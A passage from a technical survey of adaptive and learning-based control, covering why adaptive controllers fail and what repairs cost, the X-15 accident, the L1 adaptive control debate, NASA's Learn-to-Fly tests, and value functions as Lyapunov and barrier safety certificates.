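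A limit on speed also adds lag. Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate*, write that this lag can cause pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft swinging, and cite crashes during the development of the Saab Gripen fighter. The controller has both the command it computed and the command that the limits allow, so they treat the difference as a known disturbance and correct the adaptation law for it. The filter that enforces the speed limit adds lag of its own, so they needed a more elaborate law. Their stability proof requires known bounds on how far the plant can differ from its model.

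A controller can also fail simply by acting on a wrong estimate as if it were true. Suppose that $x_{t+1} = x_t + b u_t$, where $b$ is the strength of the actuator, and that the controller has an estimate $\hat b$. If it trusts the estimate completely, it applies $u_t = -x_t/\hat b$ to remove the deviation in one step, and the result is

$$x_{t+1} = \Big(1 - \frac{b}{\hat b}\Big) x_t .$$

A controller that overestimates its actuator's strength only corrects deviations more slowly, but if its estimate is less than half the true value, every step overshoots by more than the original deviation. For example, if a mechanic replaces a worn actuator with one 2.5 times as strong, the deviation grows by half at every step until the estimate catches up. Annaswamy and Fradkov credit Alexander Feldbaum's 1960 work with the idea of dual control, in which the controller has to probe the plant to improve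 its estimates and be cautious while they are poor. It has to balance the two because too much probing makes control worse, while too much caution leaves it with too little information to improve its estimates.

### What the repairs cost

According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, researchers responded to these failures either by keeping the old adaptation laws and relying on excitation or by modifying the laws. The drifting gain above illustrates what each common modification achieves and what it gives up.

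A dead zone switches the adaptation off while the error is small. With the threshold at 0.5, $k_y$ stops at $-2.5$, far from the limit of $-17$, but an error of up to 0.5 may remain permanently. The threshold also has to suit the disturbance. At 0.08, the adaptation would switch off too late to prevent the instability, while with a very high threshold the controller would hardly adapt.

Leakage adds a steady pull towards zero (or another preset value), as in $\dot k_y = -g e^2 - \sigma k_y$. With $g = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ per second, the gain again comes to rest at $-2.5$. Unlike the dead zone, leakage needs no threshold, but it continues to act when nothing is wrong. Once the disturbance has gone, the gain loses 63 per cent of its value in ten seconds. This plant would only track less well, but an unstable plant would lose the gain that had kept it stable, and the controller would have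 to relearn that gain from a new error.

Projection confines the parameters to a range the designer chooses in advance, for instance $k_y$ between $-10$ and 0. This stops the drift without erasing anything inside the range, but the designer must know beforehand which gains are safe. If the plant changes so much that the right gain lies outside the range, the controller cannot reach it. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a smooth form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose full state the controller can measure. While a parameter is at the boundary, their proof can use the properties of a linear system.

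Normalisation divides the adaptation rate by a measure of the signals' size, which removes the MIT rule's sensitivity to large commands. In the two-stage example, dividing by $1 + r^2$ makes the gain converge for every constant command if $g$ is at most 2. But normalisation also slows adaptation when signals are large, which may be when speed matters most. Dividing the reactor's law by $1 + x^2$, with $g = 1$, raises the peak deviation from about 30 degrees to about 900.

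Excitation gives the controller better data without changing the adaptation law. Åström recommended a command of sufficiently low frequency and large amplitude. If the operator cannot choose the command, he suggested monitoring the excitation and, when it is poor, adding small perturbations or turning the adaptation off. However, perturbations disturb the plant, and a controller with its adaptation off cannot adjust to a change. Rohrs and colleagues warned that the usual test for excitation is not enough, because the sine wave that destabilised their example passes it. The excitation has to be at low frequencies, where the model is accurate, and even then the controller may tolerate only extremely small modelling errors.

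Some obvious repairs fail. Rohrs and colleagues report that filtering the plant's output leaves the basic problem unchanged, while filtering the error only lowers the dangerous frequency. In 1983, they concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. By 1985, they were willing to accept the algorithms where something else guaranteed stability, such as a switch to a trusted backup controller.

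Later results are more favourable. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* (2017), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, derives conditions under which all signals stay bounded from any starting point. It finds that adaptive controllers have an advantage over fixed ones where the effect of the unmodelled dynamics is small, because they can then learn the plant's parameters safely. The counterexample therefore shows that a convergence proof for an idealised plant does not guarantee safe behaviour on a real one, not that every adaptive controller is unsafe.

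### The X-15 accident

The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller happened long before this debate, to the X-15-3. It was one of the X-15s, rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew at up to Mach 6.7. Its Honeywell adaptive flight control system, the MH-96, had worked on earlier flights.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 to Mach 5.2 and a peak altitude of 266,000 feet. NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV* recounts that an electrical disturbance during the climb made the aircraft harder to control. Its heading drifted, and the drift turned into a spin. Adams radioed that the aircraft "seems squirrelly" and then that he was in a spin. His piloting and the aircraft's natural stability brought it out of the spin, but into an inverted dive at Mach 4.7. As the air thickened, the adaptive system set off a growing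 pitching oscillation. *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a later analysis of the aircraft's systems, puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and concludes that the accelerations incapacitated Adams, who died either in the break-up or on impact with the ground.

The accident began with an electrical disturbance. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces it to an experiment on board and says the adaptive system contributed to the accident. According to NASA's history of the flight, the accident board found that Adams then let the heading drift because he was distracted, misread his display and possibly had vertigo, although the cockpit instruments were working accurately. The electrical fault had added to his workload and weakened the control system as a whole. The same history attributes the break-up during re-entry to the MH-96.

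The adaptive system contributed directly to the last stage of the accident, after electrical and human causes had put the aircraft far from normal flight. Adams might still not have pulled out of the dive with a fixed controller. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, which describes a review by the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, calls it the first and only aerospace flight accident with loss of crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Few crewed vehicles have flown with such systems, and one accident is not enough to estimate a failure rate. NASA later planned an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket that borrows concepts from the X-15.

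### Learned policies

Policies that learn from reward can fail in the same ways, and also in others, such as those caused by exploration, in which the learner varies its actions at random. If one command in 100,000 did damage, a machine that receives fifty commands a second would suffer damage about every 33 minutes. Reducing the randomness lowers the danger, but the learner then takes longer to find a new way to move after a change.

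Value estimates cause a different problem because they take time to correct after the plant changes. In policy iteration, as Vernade and colleagues describe it, the learner computes the value of every action under its current policy and then switches to the highest-valued action in each state. Repeating these steps leads to the best policy if the plant stays the same. Suppose an action now leads to a fall ten steps later. A simple learner that keeps its values in a table and updates each one only from the next step's value needs ten falls before that action's value reflects the danger. Neural networks and the replay of stored experience can speed up the correction, but experience recorded before the change also supports the old values.

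Even a correct value estimate can favour a policy that leaves the plant unstable. Take a plant with $x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + u_t$, a cost of $x^2 + 1000\,u^2$ per step and a discount factor of 0.8. This cost penalises control heavily and the discount factor gives little weight to the future, so the optimal policy barely intervenes and the deviation grows by about 8 per cent per step. These numbers are deliberately extreme. Unless the designer chooses the reward and the discount factor with stability in mind, an update can follow the reward perfectly and still leave the plant unstable.

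The speed of learning matters for neural networks too. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, simulated a single joint, of the sort found in a wearable robot, with the dynamics

$$x_{t+1} = 1.05\,x_t + 0.15\,x_t^3 + u_t + \text{noise} .$$

A conventional controller first moved the joint through small swings of 0.3 radians, for which the cubic term is negligible. A small network learned a correction from these data, and Lippi added it to the conventional controller for much larger swings. With the network frozen, the joint's motion diverged in 64 of 100 runs, even though the conventional controller remained active. The failure again came from a mistaken estimate, because the correction was learned from small swings and applied to large ones as if it were equally accurate there.

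Lippi then let the network keep learning during operation. The mean squared tracking errors below cover only the 36 runs in which the frozen network stayed stable, so they make the frozen network look better than it was.

| Controller | Mean squared error | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 | 0.001 |
| With frozen network | 0.122 | 0.010 |
| Learning, with capped gradient | 0.0044 | 0.0000 |
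| Learning, slow rate (0.01) | 0.710 | 14.0 |
| Learning, fast rate (0.50), no cap | 19.3 | 1.36 |

At the fast learning rate without a cap, the network overreacted to momentary errors and produced chatter, a rapid back-and-forth motion. An error of 19.3 corresponds to about 4.4 radians, close to the joint's mechanical limit of 5, and the modest variance suggests that this happened in nearly every run. Lippi reports that the slow learner lagged behind the required motion, but it may have worked tolerably in most runs and failed badly in one or a few. A single run with an error of about 22.5 among 35 runs with errors near 0.09 would produce the reported mean and variance.

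A simple model shows why a learning rate can be too high or too low. Suppose the loss has curvature $L$ and the learning rate is $\alpha$. Each update multiplies the parameter's distance from its best value by $1 - \alpha L$, so the distance grows if $\alpha$ exceeds $2/L$. Lippi proves convergence below this rate, assuming that the plant settles much faster than the network learns. If the best value moves by $v$ at every step, the parameter lags behind it by about $v/(\alpha L)$. When $\alpha L = 0.01$, that is the distance the best value moves in a hundred steps.

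In practice, nobody can compute $L$ while the machine is running. Lippi instead caps the gradient, which limits the size of each update. This doesn't ensure that the learning rate is below the bound, so he calls the cap a heuristic. On the same joint, a model-reference adaptive controller had an error of 0.0062 and stayed bounded, although it could not represent the cubic stiffness. The network performed only slightly better than this older method in this test.

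## Adaptation laws with a guaranteed transient

Dead zones, leakage and projection stop an adaptive controller's parameters from drifting, but they do not tell an engineer how far the plant will stray after a change. A Lyapunov function can supply that figure in advance. For a model-reference controller with adaptation gain $\Gamma$, a standard choice is

$$V = e^\top P e + \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\tilde\theta^\top\tilde\theta ,$$

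where $e$ is the tracking error, $\tilde\theta$ is the distance of the parameters from their ideal values, and $P$ is a positive definite matrix that the designer computes from the reference model. If the plant and the model start in the same state, $V$ begins at $|\tilde\theta(0)|^2/\Gamma$. It can never rise above that value, so

$$|e(t)| \le \frac{|\tilde\theta(0)|}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(P)\,\Gamma}} \qquad \text{for all } t \ge 0,$$

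with $\lambda_{\min}(P)$ the smallest eigenvalue of $P$. The designer does not know $\tilde\theta(0)$, but can replace it with the largest value it could have if the right parameters lie in a known range. The bound then holds at every instant, including the worst one, and quadrupling the gain halves it.

Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan proposed the best-known scheme of this kind in *Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture*. The paper starts from such a bound and explains why it is not enough. A large gain adds high frequencies to the control signal and makes the loop less tolerant of delay.

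The reactor shows how steep the price is. Suppose a fixed controller already returns its temperature to the set point as $\dot x = -x$, and a fault then adds heat at an unknown constant rate $d$:

$$\dot x = -x + u + d, \qquad u = -\hat d, \qquad \dot{\hat d} = \Gamma x .$$

For unexpected heating of ten degrees a minute ($d = 1$), the bound on the deviation is one degree at $\Gamma = 100$ and a tenth of a degree at $\Gamma = 10{,}000$. The loop can tolerate a delay of about $1/\Gamma$ minutes before it goes unstable, which is 0.6 seconds at the lower gain and 0.006 seconds at the higher one. Reducing the bound by a factor of ten therefore reduces the tolerable delay by a factor of a hundred.

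### Estimate fast, act slowly

L1 adaptive control keeps the large gain but does not let the rapidly changing estimate reach the actuator directly. It assumes a plant of the form

$$\dot x = A_m x + b\,(u - \theta^\top x),$$

where $A_m$ describes the desired behaviour and $\theta$ is unknown. The controller runs a state predictor alongside the plant, with the current estimate $\hat\theta$ in place of $\theta$:

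$$\dot{\hat x} = A_m \hat x + b\,(u - \hat\theta^\top x).$$

The predictor forecasts the plant's behavior, whereas the reference model in ordinary adaptive control specifies the desired behavior. The plant and the predictor receive the same $u$, so $u$ cancels from the equation for the prediction error $\tilde x = \hat x - x$. The error then depends only on how wrong the estimate is, whatever the controller is doing.

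An adaptation law with a very large gain updates the estimate from the prediction error, and projection keeps it in the known range. The Lyapunov argument above now bounds $\tilde x$ by a constant divided by $\sqrt\Gamma$. Finally the controller computes

$$u = C(s)\,\big(\hat\theta^\top x + k_g r\big),$$

where $r$ is the command, $k_g$ a fixed gain and $C(s)$ a low-pass filter, which passes slow signals unchanged and weakens fast ones. The estimate may oscillate rapidly, but the actuator receives mostly its slow part.

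A small prediction error does not yet make the plant safe, because the plant and the predictor could run away together. To exclude this, Cao and Hovakimyan use the L1 gain of a system, $\int_0^\infty |h(t)|\,dt$, where $h$ is the system's response to a brief pulse. It is the largest factor by which the system can magnify the peak of a signal. The designer has to choose the filter so that

$$\big\|(sI-A_m)^{-1}b\,(C(s)-1)\big\|_{\mathcal{L}_1}\,\theta_{\max} < 1 ,$$

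where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest possible sum of the absolute values of the unknown parameters. The filter leaves part of the uncertainty uncancelled, which moves the state, and the moved state produces more uncertainty. Under this condition each round of the cycle is weaker than the last.

The transient bound compares the real system with an ideal one that has the same plant and filter but uses the true $\theta$. It has the form

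$$|x(t) - x_{\text{ref}}(t)| \le \frac{\gamma_1}{\sqrt\Gamma}, \qquad |u(t) - u_{\text{ref}}(t)| \le \frac{\gamma_2}{\sqrt\Gamma},$$

where the designer can compute $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ beforehand. Cao and Hovakimyan stress the bound on the control signal, since most earlier results covered only the tracking error. However, the ideal system does not behave exactly as desired either. The filter determines the gap between them, and raising $\Gamma$ does nothing to close it.

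For the faulty reactor with $d = 1$ and the filter $C(s) = 10/(s+10)$, the figures are as follows.

| Controller | Peak deviation (degrees) | Tolerable delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, $\Gamma = 100$ | 0.93 | 0.6 |
| No filter, $\Gamma = 10{,}000$ | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| L1, $\Gamma = 10{,}000$ | 0.78 | 9.3 |
| L1, as $\Gamma$ grows without limit | 0.77 | 9.4 |

Without the filter, the adaptation gain sets both the speed of estimation and the tolerable delay. With the filter, its bandwidth sets how fast the controller acts, so the designer can raise the gain as far as the computer allows without reducing the tolerable delay. The trade-off between error and tolerable delay remains but is less severe. In the limit of large $\Gamma$, a filter ten times as fast would cut the peak error to about 0.1 degrees and the tolerable delay to 0.9 seconds.

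The filter also limits how large a change the guarantee covers. If the unknown is the reactor's own heating coefficient $a$ in $\dot x = a x + u$, this filter meets the L1 condition for values of $a$ up to about 5.4. A rise to 10, like the one the fresh catalyst caused earlier, would need a faster filter, which would shorten the tolerable delay.

Besides delay, an actuator that is stronger than expected can also cause instability. In this example, the L1 controller with $\Gamma = 10{,}000$ becomes unstable if the actuator is just over 10 per cent stronger than the predictor assumes, while the controller without a filter stays stable at any strength. Designers can correct this weakness. Banerjee (2019), in *L1 Adaptive Controller*, includes a term that pulls the predictor towards the plant. With a suitable term, the reactor stays stable with an actuator 25 times too strong, but with a higher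 peak of 0.93 degrees. *Guaranteed Transient Performance with L1 Adaptive Controller* instead has the controller estimate the actuator's strength along with the other unknowns.

Banerjee also lists the proofs' requirements: the uncertainty must not change too steeply with the state, the dynamics left out of the model must be stable, and the designer must know the sign and approximate strength of each actuator's effect. Damage that reverses a control surface's effect would violate the last requirement. The usual scheme also excludes plants that first respond in the wrong direction. Banerjee's modified control law removes that restriction but performs slightly worse, and only simulations support it.

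### The dispute over what the filter leaves

With the reactor's filter, the control signal obeys $\dot u = -10\,(u + \hat d)$, and the predictor obeys $\dot{\hat x} + \hat x = u + \hat d$. Substituting one into the other gives $\dot u = -10\,(\dot{\hat x} + \hat x)$, and so, if everything starts at zero,

$$u = -10\Big(\hat x + \int_0^t \hat x\,dt\Big).$$

The estimate $\hat d$ no longer appears in the formula. It affects $u$ only through $\hat x$, which fast adaptation keeps close to the measured $x$. Replacing $\hat x$ with $x$ gives a PI (proportional-integral) controller, a fixed linear controller widely used in industry that responds to the present deviation and its accumulated total. The last row of the table therefore describes a controller that does not adapt its gains.

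*Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control* (2014) proves this for plants whose full state the controller can measure. Whatever estimates the adaptation law produces, the control signal equals that of a PI controller plus a perturbation, which dies out if the system stays bounded. The paper also proves that if the PI controller cannot stabilise the plant, the L1 controller cannot either. The reactor above is therefore unstable under L1 control whenever $a$ is 10 or more, no matter how fast the controller adapts. The law $\dot k = g x^2$ had no such limit on $a$, although its peak could be enormous. *When is a Parameterized Controller Suitable for Adaptive Control?* (2014) notes that the proofs concern a command of zero and a first-order filter, and that model-reference controllers can stabilise some systems that no fixed linear controller can.

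Other critics question whether the scheme is new or useful. Ortega, Panteley and Bobtsov (2015), in *Comments on 'comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers'*, call the claim of a "new architecture" specious. *What is L1 adaptive control* points out that designers had already used filters in adaptive control. *L1-Adaptive Control*, a 2014 paper by Petros Ioannou, Anuradha Annaswamy and five others, analyses a simple plant and concludes that the filter worsens performance and robust stability. The reactor example partly supports both sides. At $\Gamma = 10{,}000$, the filter makes the loop far more tolerant of delay but, without the correction to the predictor, far less tolerant of a strong actuator.

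Hovakimyan's research group responded to the 2014 paper with a notice that called the paper's theoretical claims "still plainly wrong" and linked to a rebuttal. The group's *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* describes the main contribution as separating estimation from control, which allows arbitrarily fast adaptation while keeping the tolerable delay above a fixed minimum, with performance bounds known in advance. *L1 Adaptive Control and its Transition to Aerospace Applications* (2021) gives a more technical answer, in which the limiting controller cannot be implemented because it would have to invert the plant's dynamics, but fast estimation supplies an approximate inverse.

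That answer fails in the case the critics analysed. Recovering $d$ exactly as $\dot x + x - u$ would require differentiating a noisy measurement, but the first-order filter removes the derivative and leaves a PI controller that is easy to build. The answer is stronger where the controller measures only some of the states or the designer wants a more complicated filter. Even there, researchers in Hovakimyan's group have acknowledged a close relation to non-adaptive control. Kim, Kharisov and Hovakimyan, in *Filter Design for L1 Adaptive Output–Feedback Controller*, show that the ideal controller is equivalent to a disturbance observer, an older device that infers a disturbance from the plant's response and subtracts it.

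The transient bound holds despite both equivalences, and an operator who needs the temperature to stay within a degree has no reason to mind if a fixed controller could do the same. But the equivalences change how we should understand the guarantee. The controller cancels whatever is disturbing the plant at the moment, without needing to identify what has changed. It can therefore respond to a tenth change as quickly as to the first, but what it learned from the first nine does not improve its response.

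The very large gain also makes the equations stiff, as *Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018) acknowledges while defending the method against its critics. Stiff equations contain motions so fast that a computer has to take tiny steps to solve them, and the solver may fail or introduce false oscillations. Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2021), in *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models*, avoid this with an adaptation law that suits digital computers better. At each measurement, the law sets the estimate directly from the latest prediction error, then holds it constant until the next measurement. In the reactor this means $\hat d \approx -\tilde x/T$, where $T$ is the time between measurements, so the sampling rate acts as the gain.

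### Letting the reference model bend

A closed-loop reference model also allows fast adaptation, without a filter on the control signal. Feeding the tracking error back into the model moves it towards the plant, so the remaining error is smaller and the adaptation law reacts less strongly. Gibson, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2013) study this approach in *On Adaptive Control with Closed-loop Reference Models* because adaptive systems tend to oscillate as they converge, and more so the faster they adapt. They prove smaller bounds on the parameters' total movement, measured by the integral of their squared rate of change.

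For the faulty reactor, the modified model is

$$\dot x_m = -x_m + \ell\,(x - x_m).$$

With $\Gamma = 100$ and no feedback ($\ell = 0$), the model stays at zero, so the tracking error equals the temperature deviation and both peak at 0.93 degrees. Raising $\ell$ to 19 lowers the peak tracking error to 0.37 degrees, without oscillation, and increases the tolerable delay from 0.6 to 16 seconds. But the tracking error is measured from the model, which has now left the set point, and the temperature deviates from the set point by up to 1.5 degrees.

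Gibson and colleagues call the underlying effect peaking and propose a choice of the feedback gain that minimises it. The designer should check the bound on $x$ itself, because the distance from a shifting reference model does not show whether $x$ has passed a physical limit, such as a vessel's maximum temperature.

In *Low-Frequency Learning and Fast Adaptation in Model Reference Adaptive Control*, Yucelen and Haddad also leave the control signal unfiltered. They add a filtering term to the adaptation law to address the high-frequency oscillations that fast learning can cause.

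### A tube around a planned path

The bounds so far concern plants that are linear apart from the unknown part. A drone that tilts far over is not like this. The method of Gahlawat and colleagues handles nonlinear plants by combining L1 adaptation with contraction, a property by which a suitable controller draws any two trajectories of the known dynamics together. A planner computes a path $x_d(t)$ from the known dynamics, and the method aims to guarantee, with high probability, that

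$$\|x(t) - x_d(t)\| < \rho \qquad \text{for all } t \ge 0 .$$

The states within distance $\rho$ of the path form a tube, and the designer can compute its width before the flight. If the planner keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles, the drone should not hit them even while its model is poor.

Meanwhile, the controller learns the unknown part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error estimate with each prediction. As the model improves, the tube narrows, and the planner can use the learned dynamics to choose better paths. A race car, for instance, would start with a wide tube that leaves it little choice of path and could later take a faster line. Gahlawat and colleagues want the tube to exist however good or bad the learned model is, so that slow learning reduces performance but not safety. For a given robustness margin, the controller alone can guarantee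 a tube only down to a certain width, and learning reduces the uncertainty behind that limit.

The guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions. The unknown part must act through the same channels as the actuators, so that some command could cancel it. Its size and how fast it changes with the state and over time must have known bounds. The known dynamics must admit a contracting controller, and the planner must find a path whose tube stays within the allowed states. The learning requires each component of the unknown part to be a sample from a Gaussian process with a known kernel, the function that specifies how similar the component's values are at nearby states.

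A gust or slow wear could satisfy these conditions. A propeller tip that breaks off changes the dynamics instantly, which violates the bound on change over time. Data from before the break also no longer describe the drone. The examples use planar drones, which move only in a vertical plane.

### Learning to fly in the air

NASA's Learn-to-Fly programme is a harder test because the aircraft starts with almost no trustworthy model. Engineers normally build an aerodynamic model from computer simulations, wind tunnel tests and repeated flight tests. Learn-to-Fly aims to replace much of that work by having the aircraft identify its own aerodynamics in flight. According to Snyder and colleagues, the controller has to keep the aircraft stable using an initial model that is a guess and may be very inaccurate.

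The aircraft was an uncrewed fixed-wing model flown by NASA's Langley Research Center. To learn the aerodynamics in flight, its software added small combinations of sine waves to the control-surface commands. The waves were orthogonal, so the software could separate each surface's effect even though they all moved at once. It then selected the terms of the aerodynamic model that best explained the measured forces and fitted their coefficients in real time. A baseline controller used the latest model to cancel unwanted dynamics, and an L1 controller compensated for the difference between the model's prediction and the aircraft's response.

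At the start, the guess may be far off, so that difference can be large and the L1 controller has the most to correct. Each improved model leaves less to correct and lets the baseline controller track the guidance commands more closely. Snyder and colleagues distinguish the L1 controller from the model by time scale. The L1 controller adapts to current conditions but has no memory of its own, while the model retains what the aircraft has learned for later use.

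Every new model, however, gives the adaptive controller a new target, and switching targets too often can destabilise even a system that is stable under each of them. At a switch, the Lyapunov function may jump by a factor of up to $\mu$, and between switches it decays at a rate $\lambda$. The stability argument therefore requires a minimum time between updates,

$$\tau_d \ge \frac{\ln \mu}{(1-a^*)\,\lambda},$$

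where $a^*$ is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much of the decay must remain. With $\mu = 2$, $\lambda = 1$ per second and $a^* = 0.5$, for example, updates must be at least 1.4 seconds apart. Under this and other assumptions, Snyder and colleagues derive transient bounds for the aircraft's states and control signals relative to an ideal controller that knows the uncertainties.

The two aims also conflicted, so the designers had to accept a less steady aircraft to learn its aerodynamics. In simulation, a controller that rejected disturbances too well suppressed the motion that the sine waves were meant to cause, which made the model harder to identify.

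In the flight tests, a safety pilot took off and landed by remote control and flew the aircraft through various conditions, including stalls, all with the automatic controller off. The pilot then engaged the autonomous mode, in which the aircraft flew back and forth between two waypoints. Snyder and colleagues report that the tests validated the scheme, and believe they were the first flights of this class of vehicle to rely on real-time modelling and robust adaptation with so little ground testing. The tests are good evidence that a real aircraft can fly while it replaces its own model, but weaker evidence about unattended recovery from damage, since a human pilot flew the riskiest phases and stood by during the rest.

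L1 control has also flown on crewed aircraft. *Safe Learning and Control with L1-Adaptation* (Hovakimyan, 2021) describes tests on a Learjet whose dynamics could be changed in flight. Hovakimyan, who co-invented the method, reports that the controller restored safe and consistent handling when engineers made the aircraft behave abnormally.

### A frozen policy above an adaptive joint

The Half-Cheetah experiment of Vernade and colleagues (August 2026) divides control in the same way, with a policy learned from reward. The frozen policy outputs joint angles, and a controller below it computes the torques, which must change when the joints lose half their damping.

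The first experiment used a fixed lower controller, which pushes each joint towards the chosen angle in proportion to the remaining distance. It performed as well as a policy that commands torques directly until the damping changed, 200,000 steps into the deployment. After that, it did only slightly better than the torque policy. Most of the recovery therefore came from the adaptation rather than from commanding angles.

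Vernade and colleagues built the reference model by recording 200,000 steps of the healthy robot and fitting a linear system to each joint's motion. The adaptive controller is meant to make the altered joints move like the healthy ones. Because friction acts on a joint's speed, they adapted only the gain that multiplies speed. They confined this gain to a narrow range around zero and set its adaptation rate to $10^{-7}$, because anything much faster risked instability from nonlinear effects that the model omits.

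Replacing the tracking error with a one-step prediction error in effect resets the reference model to the robot's actual state at every step. This resembles a closed-loop reference model with maximum feedback. The adaptation law no longer reacts to errors accumulated over many steps, but it also no longer has a fixed trajectory to return the robot to.

Vernade and colleagues state that this substitution loses the linear theory's guarantees, which would have been weaker than the transient bounds of L1 control anyway. The published run shows the robot regaining its speed after a single change in friction. Neither the run nor the theory bounds how badly the robot might move before the gain has adapted. Vernade and colleagues present the arrangement as an illustration and name continued training of the policy as an alternative.

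## Value functions as safety certificates

An engineer would have to simulate every starting state against every disturbance, for an unlimited time, to find out how badly a plant might behave while its controller adapts. A certificate replaces this with a check on single steps. Suppose $U$ is a function of the state and, from every state with $U \le 5$, one step under the controller leads to another state with $U \le 5$. Every later step then also starts from such a state, so a plant that starts in this set never leaves it. The engineer must check every state in the set, but only one step ahead from each.

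Finding a suitable function is the hard part. A reinforcement learner already computes a value function over states, and under some conditions this is a safety certificate.

### The cost-to-go as a Lyapunov function

The clearest case is the linear-quadratic regulator, the standard optimal controller for a linear plant $s_{t+1} = As_t + Ba_t$. Each step costs

$$c_t = s_t^\top Q s_t + a_t^\top R a_t ,$$

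where the matrices $Q$ and $R$ set the price of deviation and of effort. The optimal cost-to-go $J^*(s)$ is the smallest total cost that any controller can achieve from state $s$, without discounting. Along the optimal path, $J^*(s_t)$ is $c_t + c_{t+1} + c_{t+2} + \cdots$, while $J^*(s_{t+1})$ is the same sum without its first term. Subtracting gives the identity that Vernade and colleagues use to connect the two fields:

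$$J^*(s_{t+1}) - J^*(s_t) = -c_t .$$

Under the optimal controller, the cost-to-go $J^*$ falls at each step by the cost incurred. If every state except the target has a positive cost, $J^*$ is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and decreasing at every step until the state reaches the target, which makes it a Lyapunov function. For the plant $x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t$ with a cost of $x^2 + 1000u^2$ per step, the optimal cost-to-go is about $216x^2$, and the optimal controller multiplies $x$ by about 0.905 at each step. Starting from $x = 1$, the cost-to-go drops from 216 to 177 in one step, and the difference of 39 is the cost of that step.

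The subtraction works for any policy on any deterministic plant, provided the total cost is finite. Linearity only supplies a formula for $J^*$. But the identity proves stability only if the cost has the right form. If the cost for the same plant is $u^2$ alone, the optimal policy is to do nothing, so the cost-to-go is zero everywhere while the deviation grows by 10 per cent a step. A reward for forward speed, like the Half-Cheetah's, also fails because it has no target state at which the cost is zero, so the value function cannot prove that the system returns to one.

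Discounting breaks the identity too. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the cost-to-go satisfies $J_\gamma(s_t) = c_t + \gamma J_\gamma(s_{t+1})$, and rearranging gives

$$J_\gamma(s_{t+1}) - J_\gamma(s_t) = \frac{(1-\gamma)J_\gamma(s_t) - c_t}{\gamma} .$$

The discounted total $J_\gamma$ falls only where the cost of the present step exceeds $(1-\gamma)J_\gamma$. For the plant above at $\gamma = 0.8$, the optimal policy lets the deviation grow by 8 per cent a step, as an earlier example showed. At $x = 1$ the step cost is 1.3, below the required 4.2, so $J_\gamma$ rises from 20.9 to 24.4. The optimal policy would be stable for any discount factor above about 0.90. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the general reason, which is that a small discount factor favours policies that optimise only a few steps ahead.

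However, a rising discounted value does not prove that the plant is unstable. Suppose a machine incurs a cost of 1, then 10, and then rests at its target at zero cost. At $\gamma = 0.8$, its cost-to-go is 9 at the start and 10 one step later, although it is about to arrive. A test that compared values two steps apart would accept this path. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) examines whether a discounted value function can certify a policy itself or at least help to construct a certificate. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* uses value functions to help construct one. It learns a value function in simulation for swinging up a pole hinged to a cart, and treats it as a control Lyapunov function, a function that some available action can always decrease.

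### Coming back, staying inside and the worst margin

A Lyapunov function proves that the plant returns to a target. The condition, now with a strict inequality, is

$$U\big(f(s,\pi(s))\big) < U(s) \qquad \text{for all } s \neq s^* \text{ with } U(s) \le c .$$

The states with $U \le c$ then belong to the region of attraction, the set of states from which the controller brings the plant back. If $U$ shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at each step, it also gives an upper bound on how long the return takes.

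A barrier function proves that the plant never leaves a set. It is non-negative on the safe states and satisfies

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\kappa)\,h(s_t), \quad 0 < \kappa \le 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \dot h \ge -\kappa h$$

in continuous time. The plant may approach the boundary, where $h = 0$, but has to slow down as it does so. A barrier function proves nothing about progress, and a robot that stands still in a safe place satisfies it for ever. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, define barriers with the opposite sign to stress the likeness to Lyapunov functions. Every Lyapunov function $U$ supplies a family of barriers $h = c - U$, one for each level $c$.

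The obvious measure of safety is often not a valid barrier. For a car heading for a wall at speed $v$, the distance $d$ is non-negative on all the states that are not yet crashes, but at one metre and 20 metres a second no braking will help. If the brakes can decelerate the car at a rate $b$, a barrier that works is

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

the distance that would remain after the hardest possible stop. Under full braking $h$ stays constant.

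The same formula is a reachability value function, which gives the worst future margin to failure if the controller does its best against the worst disturbance. With $\ell(s)$ for the present margin, here the distance $d$, it satisfies

$$W(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a \min_\eta W\big(f(s,a)+\eta\big)\Big\} .$$

Wherever $W(s) \ge 0$, some action keeps $W$ non-negative whatever the disturbance. An ordinary value function adds up what happens along the path, so good later steps can compensate for a disaster. $W$ prevents this by taking the minimum safety margin along the path instead. Dawson and colleagues describe the calculation as a game between the controller and an adversary of limited strength. The traditional solution covers the state space with a fine mesh, which takes too much computation in high dimensions. A controller that always maximises the margin can also be needlessly cautious,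 since it keeps retreating even when it is far from danger.

All three guarantees need a bound on the disturbances. Without one, even a small risk at each step builds up over a long run. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) proposes controlling the long-run probability of staying safe directly, using a one-step condition on that probability instead of on the state.

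### How a certificate goes stale

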